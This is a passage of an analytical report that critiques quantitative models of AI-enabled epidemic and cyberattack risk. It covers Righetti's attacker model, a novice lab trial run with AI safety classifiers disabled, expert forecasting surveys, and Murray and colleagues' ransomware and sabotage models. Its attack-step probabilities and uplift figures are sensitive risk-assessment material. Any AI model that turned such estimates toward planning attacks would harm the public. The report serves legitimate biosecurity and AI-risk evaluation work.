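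### Raising capability and intent together

Righetti also varied one or two parameters for people with STEM bachelor's degrees while the simulation drew the others at random. Raising their laboratory success to about 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their intent to one per million, with laboratory success unchanged, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

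The central estimates reproduce this pattern and help to explain it:

| Change for STEM bachelors only | Effect on their own attacks | Effect on total risk | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 2,000 |
| Laboratory success 1% to 10% | 10× | 2.7× | 5,500 |
| Intent 0.03 to 1 per million | 33× | 7.2× | 14,000 |
| Both | 333× | 65× | 130,000 |

Each change looks modest on its own partly because STEM bachelors pose only a fifth of the baseline risk. Even a tenfold increase in their attacks doesn't change the risk from PhDs. When both parameters rise, the two increases multiply, and STEM bachelors account for almost all the risk.

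The experiment raises intent 33-fold but laboratory success only tenfold, so it does not show that intent matters more. Righetti presents it as a basis for a sensitivity analysis that others could build. If AI makes attacks easier and so leads more people to attempt them, an assessment that measures only the change in capability will underestimate the increase in risk. Righetti expects such effects to be hard to measure.

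### Which inputs cause the spread

Righetti attributes the width of the baseline results to uncertainty about radicalisation among PhDs and to the tail of epidemic severity, but gives no sensitivity index to support this. The published ranges allow a rough check using log-variance shares, which were calculated for this report.

The check works by successive subtraction. The range for capable people covers A, L and O. The range for the yearly chance of an epidemic adds R and E, and the range for deaths adds D. The increase in log-variance at each stage shows how much the added parameters contribute:

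- Deaths have a log-variance of 2.774 and the chance of an epidemic has 1.668, so severity contributes 1.106.
- Epidemic take-off (E) has a log-variance of 0.178, from its own range.
- Capable people have a log-variance of 0.760.
- Intent accounts for the rest, 1.668 − 0.178 − 0.760 = 0.730.

Severity then accounts for about 40% of the spread, the number of capable people for 27%, intent for 26% and take-off for 6%. In the first AI scenario, the corresponding shares are 36%, 33%, 25% and 6%.

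Those percentages are less exact than they look. The lower end of the range for an epidemic, 0.02% a year, could have been rounded from anything between 0.015% and 0.025%. That rounding alone could put severity's share anywhere from 31% to 46%, with intent's share falling from 35% to 20% as severity's rises, so at one extreme intent's share is larger than severity's.

A second problem is that subtraction gives severity a smaller log-variance than its stated range implies. That range, 0.1 million to 10 million deaths, has a log-variance of 1.96, almost twice the 1.106 above. Using the stated range raises severity's share to 54%, but expected deaths should then span a factor of about 530, and the published range spans only 240. The mismatch is clearer in the second AI scenario, where severity spans a factor of 1,000 (0.1 million to 100 million deaths) but expected deaths span a factor of only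 about 250 (4,000 to 985,000). A product of independent variables cannot have a narrower range than any one of them, so the simulation must treat severity differently from what the published ranges suggest, perhaps by cutting off the tails.

Intent may also matter more than the subtraction shows. The yearly chance of an attack ranges from 0.02% to 6% for PhDs alone, a factor of 300, and from 0.1% to 8% for the three groups together, a factor of 80. The combined range is narrower because, when a simulation draws each group's intent independently, a high value for one group can offset a low value for another. But much of the uncertainty about intent is common to all groups. If very few people of any background want to start an epidemic, the estimates for PhDs, STEM bachelors and others are all too high, and the errors don't offset each other.

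Looking at PhDs alone removes that effect. The table compares the results.

| Input | By subtraction | With severity's stated range | PhDs only, with stated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 40% | 54% | 38% |
| Intent | 26% | 20% | 38% |
| Capable people | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Epidemic take-off | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The last column agrees with Righetti's written account. Severity ranks first or joint first in every version, and the rank of intent depends on whether the groups share the same uncertainty. This ranking does not replace a formal global analysis, which would need the model's code and an assumption about how strongly intent is correlated between groups.

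### The evidence on intent

Righetti estimates intent from four kinds of evidence. Databases and case studies of terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest about two cases in thirty years in which someone with a STEM degree might have pursued an epidemic weapon, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. The second kind of evidence is other rare violence. Commercial pilots have deliberately crashed aircraft about once per three million pilot-years, and Righetti considers epidemic terrorism at least ten times rarer. The third method gives a lower bound by multiplying the number of people who hold beliefs that might justify mass killing by the share of extremists who act on their views. Righetti treats the fourth, a forecasting survey with answers as high as 100 per million, as an upper bound.

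Righetti's figure from rare violence, 0.1 per million, is based on plots to assassinate US presidents and appears to contain a mistake. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but the appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, since 32 plots since the Second World War among about 175 million adults is about one per 430 million person-years. The corrected rate is about 0.0025 per million.

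The mistake's effect on the result is hard to determine because Righetti combines the evidence by judgement. The final estimate for STEM bachelors, 0.03 per million, happens to be midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected rate, the midpoint would be 0.005, a sixth of that estimate. If intent in all three groups fell by the same factor, expected deaths at baseline would drop from 2,000 to about 330 a year, but each group's share of the attacks would stay the same. The appendix gives an even lower general rate of one in a billion (one in 50 million to one in five billion), a thirtieth of the main model's figure for STEM bachelors.

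The main estimate also looks high compared with the number of known cases. A rate of 0.03 per million, applied to all 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees and not only the capable ones, gives 0.6 people a year who put in at least a month of effort, or 18 in thirty years, while the case studies found about two. Secrecy could explain the difference. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions is above ten a year. If plots to start an epidemic are as badly under-recorded, the estimate of 18 is not too high.

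More research in open sources may not settle this. Righetti expects intent to be harder to estimate than the other parameters. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a good estimate for one decade may not hold for the next. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

### The evidence on severity

Of the uncertain inputs, severity has the best evidence, but it still causes much of the spread. Nobody has deliberately started an epidemic of this kind, so Righetti uses natural ones, for which records go back to 1600. Most of the sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Much of that average comes from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, and without them the averages drop to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. The main uncertainty is therefore how much weight to give disasters larger than any in living memory.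 The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical record implies.

The range from 0.1 to 10 million deaths combines chance variation between epidemics with uncertainty about their average size. Righetti chose its ends to match individual epidemics, one like Ebola and one slightly smaller than COVID-19. Expected annual harm depends on the average size, not on the variation between epidemics. Estimates of the average, with and without the extreme tail, run from 0.4 to 4.5 million deaths, a factor of 11. If this narrower range reflects the real uncertainty, severity's share of the spread drops to about 25%, below capable people at 34% and intent at 33%.

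So severity causes between a quarter and a half of the spread, depending on what is being estimated. A government that wants to know how many people might die in an actual attack faces the full hundredfold variation. The variation is much smaller for a long-run average used to compare policies, unless the government takes the chance of 100 million deaths seriously.

Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose a virus because it is easy to make, which would lower the toll, or because it is deadly, which would raise it. Righetti mentions both possibilities but adjusts for neither.

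### The review by experts and forecasters

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They gave 5th and 95th percentiles for each parameter, saw the model's results for those values, and could then give final estimates that differed from the results. Their median estimates were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic (0.01% to 1%) and 2,000 expected deaths (100 to 68,000), very close to Righetti's estimates. In the first AI scenario, their median estimates were 0.6% and 8,000 deaths.

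This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards the same values. A larger survey whose respondents had not seen the estimates produced a similar median, about 0.3% a year, though that figure included laboratory accidents. The reviewers also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

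The reviewers' uncertainty grew at each stage of the model, with a typical range of about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The variances on a log scale are therefore in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. Subtracting each stage's variance from the next attributes about 11% of the reviewers' spread to the number of capable people, 33% to intent and take-off together, and 56% to severity. This calculation is again rough and uses rounded figures, but it gives severity more weight than Righetti's own ranges do.

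The reviewers disagreed about which groups were more likely to intend an attack. Four thought that technically educated people were less likely to radicalise, for reasons such as greater financial success, and two argued the opposite. Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as willing to attack as STEM bachelor's graduates. If the four are right, STEM bachelor's graduates may already be the larger source of attacks, with or without AI.

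The six experts were also cautious about the link between capability and intent. One reviewer considered raising intent in the AI scenario but decided that would be too speculative. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose about fivefold with AI, from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's rose elevenfold. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They had a higher baseline than Righetti and expected AI to add much less to it.

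### What laboratory trials have added

When Righetti wrote the report, there was no public trial of how well novices perform this kind of laboratory work. There is now one of reasonable size, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. A random half had ordinary internet access, and the other half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

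In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get further without helping many more of them finish.

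The result was a surprise because AI had done well on written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A modeller who had estimated laboratory success from such tests would have predicted a much larger effect.

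For Righetti's model, the trial narrows the estimate of AI uplift more than the estimate of laboratory success. The pooled interval for uplift spans a factor of 3.5, while the model's range for STEM bachelors' success, 0.1% to 4%, spans a factor of 40. The internet group's 6.6% lies above that whole range, but the two figures measure different things. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on a simpler virus than the model assumes, which made success easier, but they had only eight weeks. The survey answers Righetti used imply that people who persist for at least six months account for 85% of STEM bachelors' chances of success. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

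The trial also does not rule out the first AI scenario, which requires a gain of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the three core tasks extends to a 2.6-fold increase, which would be a gain of almost 11 points from a base of 6.6%. The pooled estimate suggests that a gain of that size is unlikely for mid-2025 models, but those models are now well over a year old.

Even if the pooled estimate is right, it changes the model's result very little. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.4 for STEM bachelors and others but doesn't help PhDs, total risk rises by 11%, or about 200 expected deaths a year. At the top of the interval, a 2.6-fold uplift, total risk rises by about 40%. PhDs supply most of the attacks at baseline, so helping novices adds relatively little risk unless the help is large.

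Forecasters reached a similar view without using the model. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial's results and the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack. The median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 27%, five times the actual rate. After participants learned the results, their median forecast for an outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's answers by then, so the trial's results may not be the only reason.

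Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would mean if it found a fivefold uplift, with 25% success against 5%. The median chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original figure. In Righetti's model, multiplying both novice groups' laboratory success by five while leaving PhDs unchanged also doubles the risk.

Neither calculation covers help for experts, and the trial did not test any experts. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small or short. GovAI recommends piloting trial designs for experts now, since those trials will be harder to run. PhDs pose about three quarters of the baseline risk, but until such trials exist, the 5% to 50% range for their laboratory success still rests on the same conflicting expert opinion.

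## A 2025 survey of forecasts for AI-enabled epidemics

In July 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a deadly human-caused epidemic was in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities. According to TIME, they were questioned between December 2024 and February 2025. Righetti's smaller group of reviewers had a more complex task, giving a value for every parameter of a model.

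Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories, and others from think tanks or workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about the subject than other biologists do, which would raise the median forecast.

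The forecasts were for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This event is broader than the one in Righetti's model because it includes laboratory accidents and state programmes as well as lone attackers, though its minimum death toll is ten times higher. Because the definition sets only a minimum, the forecasts also leave out most of the uncertainty about severity. Someone who expects such an epidemic to kill 200,000 people and someone who expects 20 million can both give an annual probability of 0.3%, although their expected annual deaths would be 600 and 60,000.

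### How far AI moved the forecasts

The respondents considered thirteen AI capabilities, each time assuming that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had found the capability. The table gives the experts' median forecasts for the scenarios the institute highlights.

| Scenario | Median forecast for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% | 5 |
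| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The superforecasters' results were similar. In the troubleshooting scenario, the bar was the score of the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments.

Oddly, the forecast rose more if AI succeeded on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. The two medians are close, and with 46 experts the gap may be noise. But the gap could also be real, because an AI system that troubleshoots as well as top virologists could help trained people too, whereas the influenza scenario mentions only non-experts. In Righetti's model, trained biologists account for most of the attacks at baseline, so helping them would add substantially to the total.

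The fivefold rise is not a clean estimate of AI's effect. The baseline already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability, so it is a mixture:

baseline = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that AI reaches the capability in time and r is the risk if it doesn't. If q were 10%, r would be 0.17%, and AI would multiply the risk by nine. (Medians need not obey this equation exactly, because the middle respondent can be a different person for each question.) There is also an error in the other direction. A world where AI passes this test by early 2026 is probably one where AI is advancing quickly in general, and respondents may have raised their forecasts for that reason too.

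### Safeguards

The institute also asked how the forecast would change if governments and companies adopted two sets of measures. The first would require leading AI models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and to be protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over baseline. The forecast also returned close to baseline in a milder scenario, where AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza.

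Restrictions on AI models reduce AI uplift, while screening reduces a different input, the success probability of anyone who needs to buy DNA, with or without AI. Screening should therefore also lower the risk that existed before AI, so AI could add more than the 0.1 percentage points between that baseline and 0.4%. For example, if screening cut the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still be doubling the risk.

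### Predicting when AI would reach the capability

The median respondent thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The institute that ran the survey thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

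The yearly risk should then have been about 1.5% by the experts' own forecasts. But when Parry and colleagues asked a very similar question later in 2025, the median answer was again 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have made the answer higher.

The samples differ, so this comparison does not directly show whether people update as they said they would. Surveying the same experts again, as the institute told TIME it planned to do, would be a better check. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the fivefold figure. The respondents may have pictured an AI system that could pass the test and also make a large difference in a laboratory. The laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit of that kind from mid-2025 models.

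### Disagreement about the baseline

The institute's chart of the 2025 results shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. These intervals show how precise the estimated median is, and they can be narrow even when respondents disagree widely. Quartiles are more useful here because they show how spread out the answers are. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the baseline risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more.

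| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists, against baseline (2025 survey) | 5 |
| Half of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks, against 5% (Parry and colleagues) | 4.3 |
| Upper quartile against lower quartile of baseline forecasts (Parry and colleagues) | 200 |
| Upper quartile against median | 3.3 |
| Median against lower quartile | 60 |

The middle half of the forecasters therefore span a factor of 200, while the AI scenarios move the median by a factor of four or five. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator accepts a yearly risk of up to 0.5%. A forecaster at the lower quartile who expects a fivefold AI effect goes from 0.005% to 0.025%, which is still well within the limit. One at the upper quartile thinks the risk was already too high without the new AI system. A fivefold effect pushes the risk over the limit only for forecasters who start between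 0.1% and 0.5%. For everyone else, the baseline determines whether the risk is acceptable, and a more precise estimate of AI's effect would not change their conclusion unless it were very different from fivefold.

Nearly all of this disagreement, though, is below the median, among people who think the risk is tiny. The gap between the median and the upper quartile is smaller than the effect of AI. In percentage points, even the gap between the two quartiles is smaller, at about 1 point, than the 1.2 points that the troubleshooting scenario adds. Forecasts of 0.005% and 0.05% differ tenfold but imply almost the same number of expected deaths. Baseline disagreement clearly exceeds the effect of AI on a ratio scale, but the two are about equal for the expected harm that AI adds.

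The fivefold figure is also a ratio of medians, and individual forecasts may have changed by very different amounts. If three forecasts rise from 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% to 0.5%, 1.5% and 2%, the median rises fivefold but the lowest rises a hundredfold. In that case, AI would reduce the disagreement among forecasters as well as raise their estimates of the risk.

AI forecasters also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four leading models' forecasts of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five. Under the assumption that AI capabilities in six months would be at the upper quartile of each model's expectations, the forecasts for 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. This is only a loose parallel, because the time horizons differ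 and the assumed gain in capability is modest.

### Why a total cannot identify the input in dispute

A forecast of total risk is the product of factors that the respondent never states. The hypothetical forecasters below all consider only attacks. The first puts the risk at 1% a year, and the others each put it at 0.005%, but for completely different reasons.

| Forecaster | Attempts per year | Chance of starting an epidemic | Chance it kills over 100,000 | Yearly risk |
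|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Low on intent | 0.0025 | 10% | 20% | 0.005% |
| Low on success | 0.5 | 0.05% | 20% | 0.005% |
| Low on severity | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The three low forecasters would each change their forecasts in response to different evidence: intelligence about terrorists' plans for the first, laboratory trials for the second and the history of epidemics for the third. They should also react differently to AI. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, all four forecasts would double. But AI could multiply that chance up to 2,000 times for the forecaster who is low on success, and only up to ten times for the others. If people with low baselines gave by far the largest multiples, that would suggest they disagree with the rest about the chance of success.

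Murray et al. and Righetti avoided the problem by asking about each parameter separately. This takes much more of each expert's time, which is presumably why the larger surveys ask for the total.

Different views of novices' laboratory skill explain only part of the disagreement. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial. They presumably held similar views on that skill, yet the lower and upper quartiles of their baseline risk forecasts were 0.01% and 0.725%, which differ by a factor of more than 70. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the trial's results, 30 left their forecast of an outbreak unchanged. The remaining disagreement could be about intent, accidents, states, severity, or the steps that come after the laboratory, but 15 people are too few to say much more.

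The medians suggest the same thing. They were 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3% for hypothetical trials in which 5%, 25% and 50% of novices with AI succeed. They lie close to a straight line that would reach about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. The typical respondent therefore seems to attribute roughly two thirds of the baseline risk to something other than novices, such as trained biologists, governments or accidents. This estimate is rough because it rests on three medians, but novices also play a minor part in Righetti's baseline. The 1.3% median is also very close to the 1.25% that experts had given in the 2025 survey for a scenario in which half of non-experts make influenza.

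Forecasters' written reasons would be better evidence than arithmetic on their medians. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, respondents explained their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become that severe, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. But this survey covered a far larger event than the epidemic surveys do, and included any AI-related cause, so severity may not be the main dispute about epidemics that kill 100,000 people.

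The median expert in that survey put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, another fivefold effect. For a catastrophe by 2030, the forecasts were 0.08% and 1%, a more than twelvefold effect, so the estimated effect of AI also depends on the period.

### Experts and superforecasters

The two groups gave similar answers in the 2025 survey, but in a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters generally predicted lower biological risks than experts did (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the median superforecaster put the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population by 2030 at 0.25%, while the median expert put it at 1.22%. That fivefold gap is as large as the effect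 of AI in the 2025 survey.

For non-engineered pathogens, the gap was only twofold, 0.5% versus 1%. Both kinds of forecast depend on how diseases spread and how well societies respond, so disagreement about those factors should affect both. The extra disagreement about engineered pathogens is probably about people's intent to cause harm, their success in making such pathogens, or how much deadlier the pathogens could be. But only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so their medians are unreliable.

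The laboratory trial allowed a rare check on forecasts of one input, the share of novices who complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 8% without AI and 16% with it, virologists predicted 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The actual rates were about 7% and 5%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy, and one trial can't establish that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk in general. The result does suggest caution about taking novices' success rates from virologists, since an error of that size would directly affect the estimated risk from novices.

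## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so modelers can count real cases, which Righetti could not do for engineered epidemics. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine models of attacks that cause financial loss, with baselines taken from incident reports, court cases and industry surveys. They ran a global sensitivity analysis and concluded that the four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, success probability and damage) contribute about equally to the uncertainty. If so, no single line of research would narrow the estimates much. But the ranges they published for one scenario suggest that the contributions are less equal. Most of their estimates of AI's effect also come from a language model simulating security experts.

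### The scenarios

The models use a scale from the research organisation RAND, which sorts cyber operations by the resources behind them, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

| Scenario | Attackers | Target | Risk with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | A lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks | Rises most |
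| OC2 data breach | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium organisations that hold sensitive data | Rises |
| OC2 sale of stolen access | The same | Small and medium firms | Rises |
| OC3 denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, small firms | The same | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Rises |
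| OC3 ransomware, large firms | The same | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Falls |
| OC4 sabotage, small target | A leading state-level cyber organisation | A regional electricity utility | Rises |
| OC4 sabotage, large target | The same | A utility serving several states | Rises |
| OC5 espionage | The top unit of a leading state | A large weapons contractor | Falls |

Apart from the large rise for amateur phishing, the size of the increase is not clearly linked to the attackers' level. Murray and colleagues included two pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI would let the same attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware it apparently would not, since better AI increases the number of gangs attacking small firms but barely changes the number attacking large ones. The results for electricity utilities are mixed. More attackers target large utilities at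 the highest level of AI, but successful attacks on them increase less than those on small utilities.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability distribution of each one depends on those that feed into it. The first inputs are scores on two benchmarks, which affect the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of passing each step of the attack, and the damage. An analyst sets the scores to match a particular AI system, and a Monte Carlo simulation produces the distribution of yearly losses. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives. Experts estimate the chance of passing each step given that the attacker has passed the one before, so the model can multiply the chances without assuming that the steps are independent.

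The Cybench benchmark consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues tie the number of attackers and their attempts to BountyBench and the damage to Cybench, though they acknowledge that neither benchmark is a good guide to tasks such as ransom negotiation.

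The modellers compare three settings: a baseline without useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and "saturated" AI that can solve the benchmarks' hardest tasks. They had to improvise somewhat to match real systems to these settings. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, which the modellers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they assumed the system could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

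The modellers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. To cover all nine scenarios, the modellers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a defender of corporate networks. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. In eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come only from these simulated experts.

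### How solid the baseline is

Ransomware criminals lock a victim's files, often steal copies, and demand payment. The baseline for ransomware attacks on small firms shows how much data a modeller has for each factor when attacks are common.

| Factor | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Success probability | 6.4% | spans a factor of about 12 |
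| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

(The range for success combines the published ranges for its separate steps. The average ransom counts the victims who refuse to pay.)

Multiplying the most likely values gives a loss of about $100 million a year.

The number of groups is the least certain input. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They estimate that 200 of these are ten-person OC3 groups, that 40% of those target small firms, that 40% of the remainder both lock and steal data, and that 29% of what is left gain entry in the way the scenario assumes. That leaves about ten groups. Their range spans a factor of 40 because they set the first three shares all low for one end and all high for the other. Independent shares would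 rarely line up this way. If each has its own 90% range, the number of groups spans a factor of about nine. The range would be wider if the figure of 700, which is fixed in both calculations, also varied.

Murray and colleagues estimated 200 attempts a year for a ten-person group, based on three rough calculations. The group's working time allows about 150 attempts, records of past successes suggest 350, and bringing in a payment every month would take about 400. They gave most weight to working time. The 350 figure assumes three or four successes per person per year, but most of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, which the model elsewhere defines as a whole group. If the records use that definition, they imply about 35 attempts per group, which is below the bottom of the published range.

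The second and third figures also depend on the success probability, because both are calculated by dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply twice as many attempts, but the estimate of successful attacks would not change. The number of successful attacks is therefore better known than either the number of attempts or the success rate. A simulation that draws these two inputs independently omits the connection between them and overstates the influence of both.

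Total payments provide another check. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The model gives about $600 million when scaled up to an estimated 3,000 people working as affiliates. This rough agreement is encouraging, and it limits how wrong the model can be about the average group's earnings. It doesn't test how many groups fit this scenario, so the count of attackers is probably still the weakest part of the baseline.

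### The delta indices

Murray and colleagues chart 108 Borgonovo delta indices, one for each of four factors in nine scenarios at three levels of AI. From the chart they conclude only that knowing any one factor is "not sufficient to explain the distribution over total risk", which they take as a sign that all the factors contribute similarly.

The conclusion doesn't follow from that observation. In the earlier two-factor example, the wide factor had two thirds of the log-variance and a delta index of only 0.40. Knowing its value would have left much of the uncertainty unexplained, even though it mattered twice as much as the other factor. Almost any product of several uncertain inputs will pass the modellers' test, whether or not the inputs are equally important.

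The delta index also makes unequal inputs look more alike. When an input's share of the log-variance is small, its delta index grows roughly with the square root of that share, so an input with four times the share has only about twice the index. A chart of delta indices could easily show four bars of broadly similar height when the variance shares differ severalfold.

Murray and colleagues published full ranges for ransomware against small firms, which are enough to calculate log-variance shares for that scenario, though they did not do so.

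| Factor | Range, no AI | Share | Range, 2025 AI | Share | Range, saturated AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 40-fold | 52% | 16-fold | 27% | 12-fold | 31% |
| Attempts per group | 7-fold | 14% | 8-fold | 16% | 10-fold | 26% |
| Success probability | 12-fold | 24% | 34-fold | 45% | 13-fold | 33% |
| Damage per success | 5-fold | 10% | 7-fold | 13% | 4-fold | 10% |

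(Damage uses the range for recovery costs, which make up most of the loss. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The factor that contributes the most uncertainty changes with the level of AI. Without AI it is the number of attackers, and with the AI of 2025 it is attack success. At saturation, three factors contribute similar amounts and damage contributes much less. This is the closest the scenario comes to the even split that Murray and colleagues describe. Damage has the smallest share at every level, whereas severity ranked first or close to it in the biological models. An ordinary ransomware attack on a small firm has a limited cost, and thousands of past cases show roughly what it is. The result might be quite different for sabotage of a power grid.

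If the factors are lognormal, the variance shares for 2025 AI correspond to delta indices of about 0.28 for success, 0.19 for attackers, 0.14 for attempts and 0.12 for damage. Success has three and a half times the variance share of damage but little more than twice the delta index. Four equal factors would each have an index of about 0.18.

The shares are consistent with the published range for total losses. For the AI of 2025, the log-variances of the four factors add up to 2.59, the same figure implied by the published range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. At saturation, the sum is 1.88 and the published range implies 1.92. The factors therefore behave as if they were nearly independent, even though each draw takes all its values from one simulated expert. The simulated experts apparently were not consistently pessimistic or optimistic about AI across the four factors.

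With the AI of 2025, three of the nine uncertain steps account for more than 90% of the uncertainty about whether an attack succeeds: getting into the network, running code there and gaining higher privileges. Most of the other steps have a chance of success above 70% and narrow uncertainty ranges. A better test of those three steps would reduce uncertainty about success more than tests of all the others.

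### Why AI's contribution gives a different ranking

The attribution of uplift addresses a separate question: how much of the change in risk comes from each factor. In a formula that only multiplies, the Shapley value of a factor is simply

ln(average with AI / average without AI)

and Murray and colleagues divide each value by the sum of all four, ignoring minus signs, to turn it into a percentage.

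No factor contributes most in every scenario. A factor that is decisive in one model can be trivial in another, or even lower the risk. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would draw more police attention to a group and require more infrastructure, and that writing code faster would solve neither problem. The number of attacks still grows because the models also allow for new attackers. The largest increases are in OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches.

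A Shapley value depends only on averages, so it would stay the same if every range became ten times wider around the same average. A factor that AI doesn't change gets a Shapley value of zero, even if its size is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The delta index instead depends on the spread, regardless of whether AI changed anything. A comparison for small-firm ransomware with saturated AI shows how much the two can differ.

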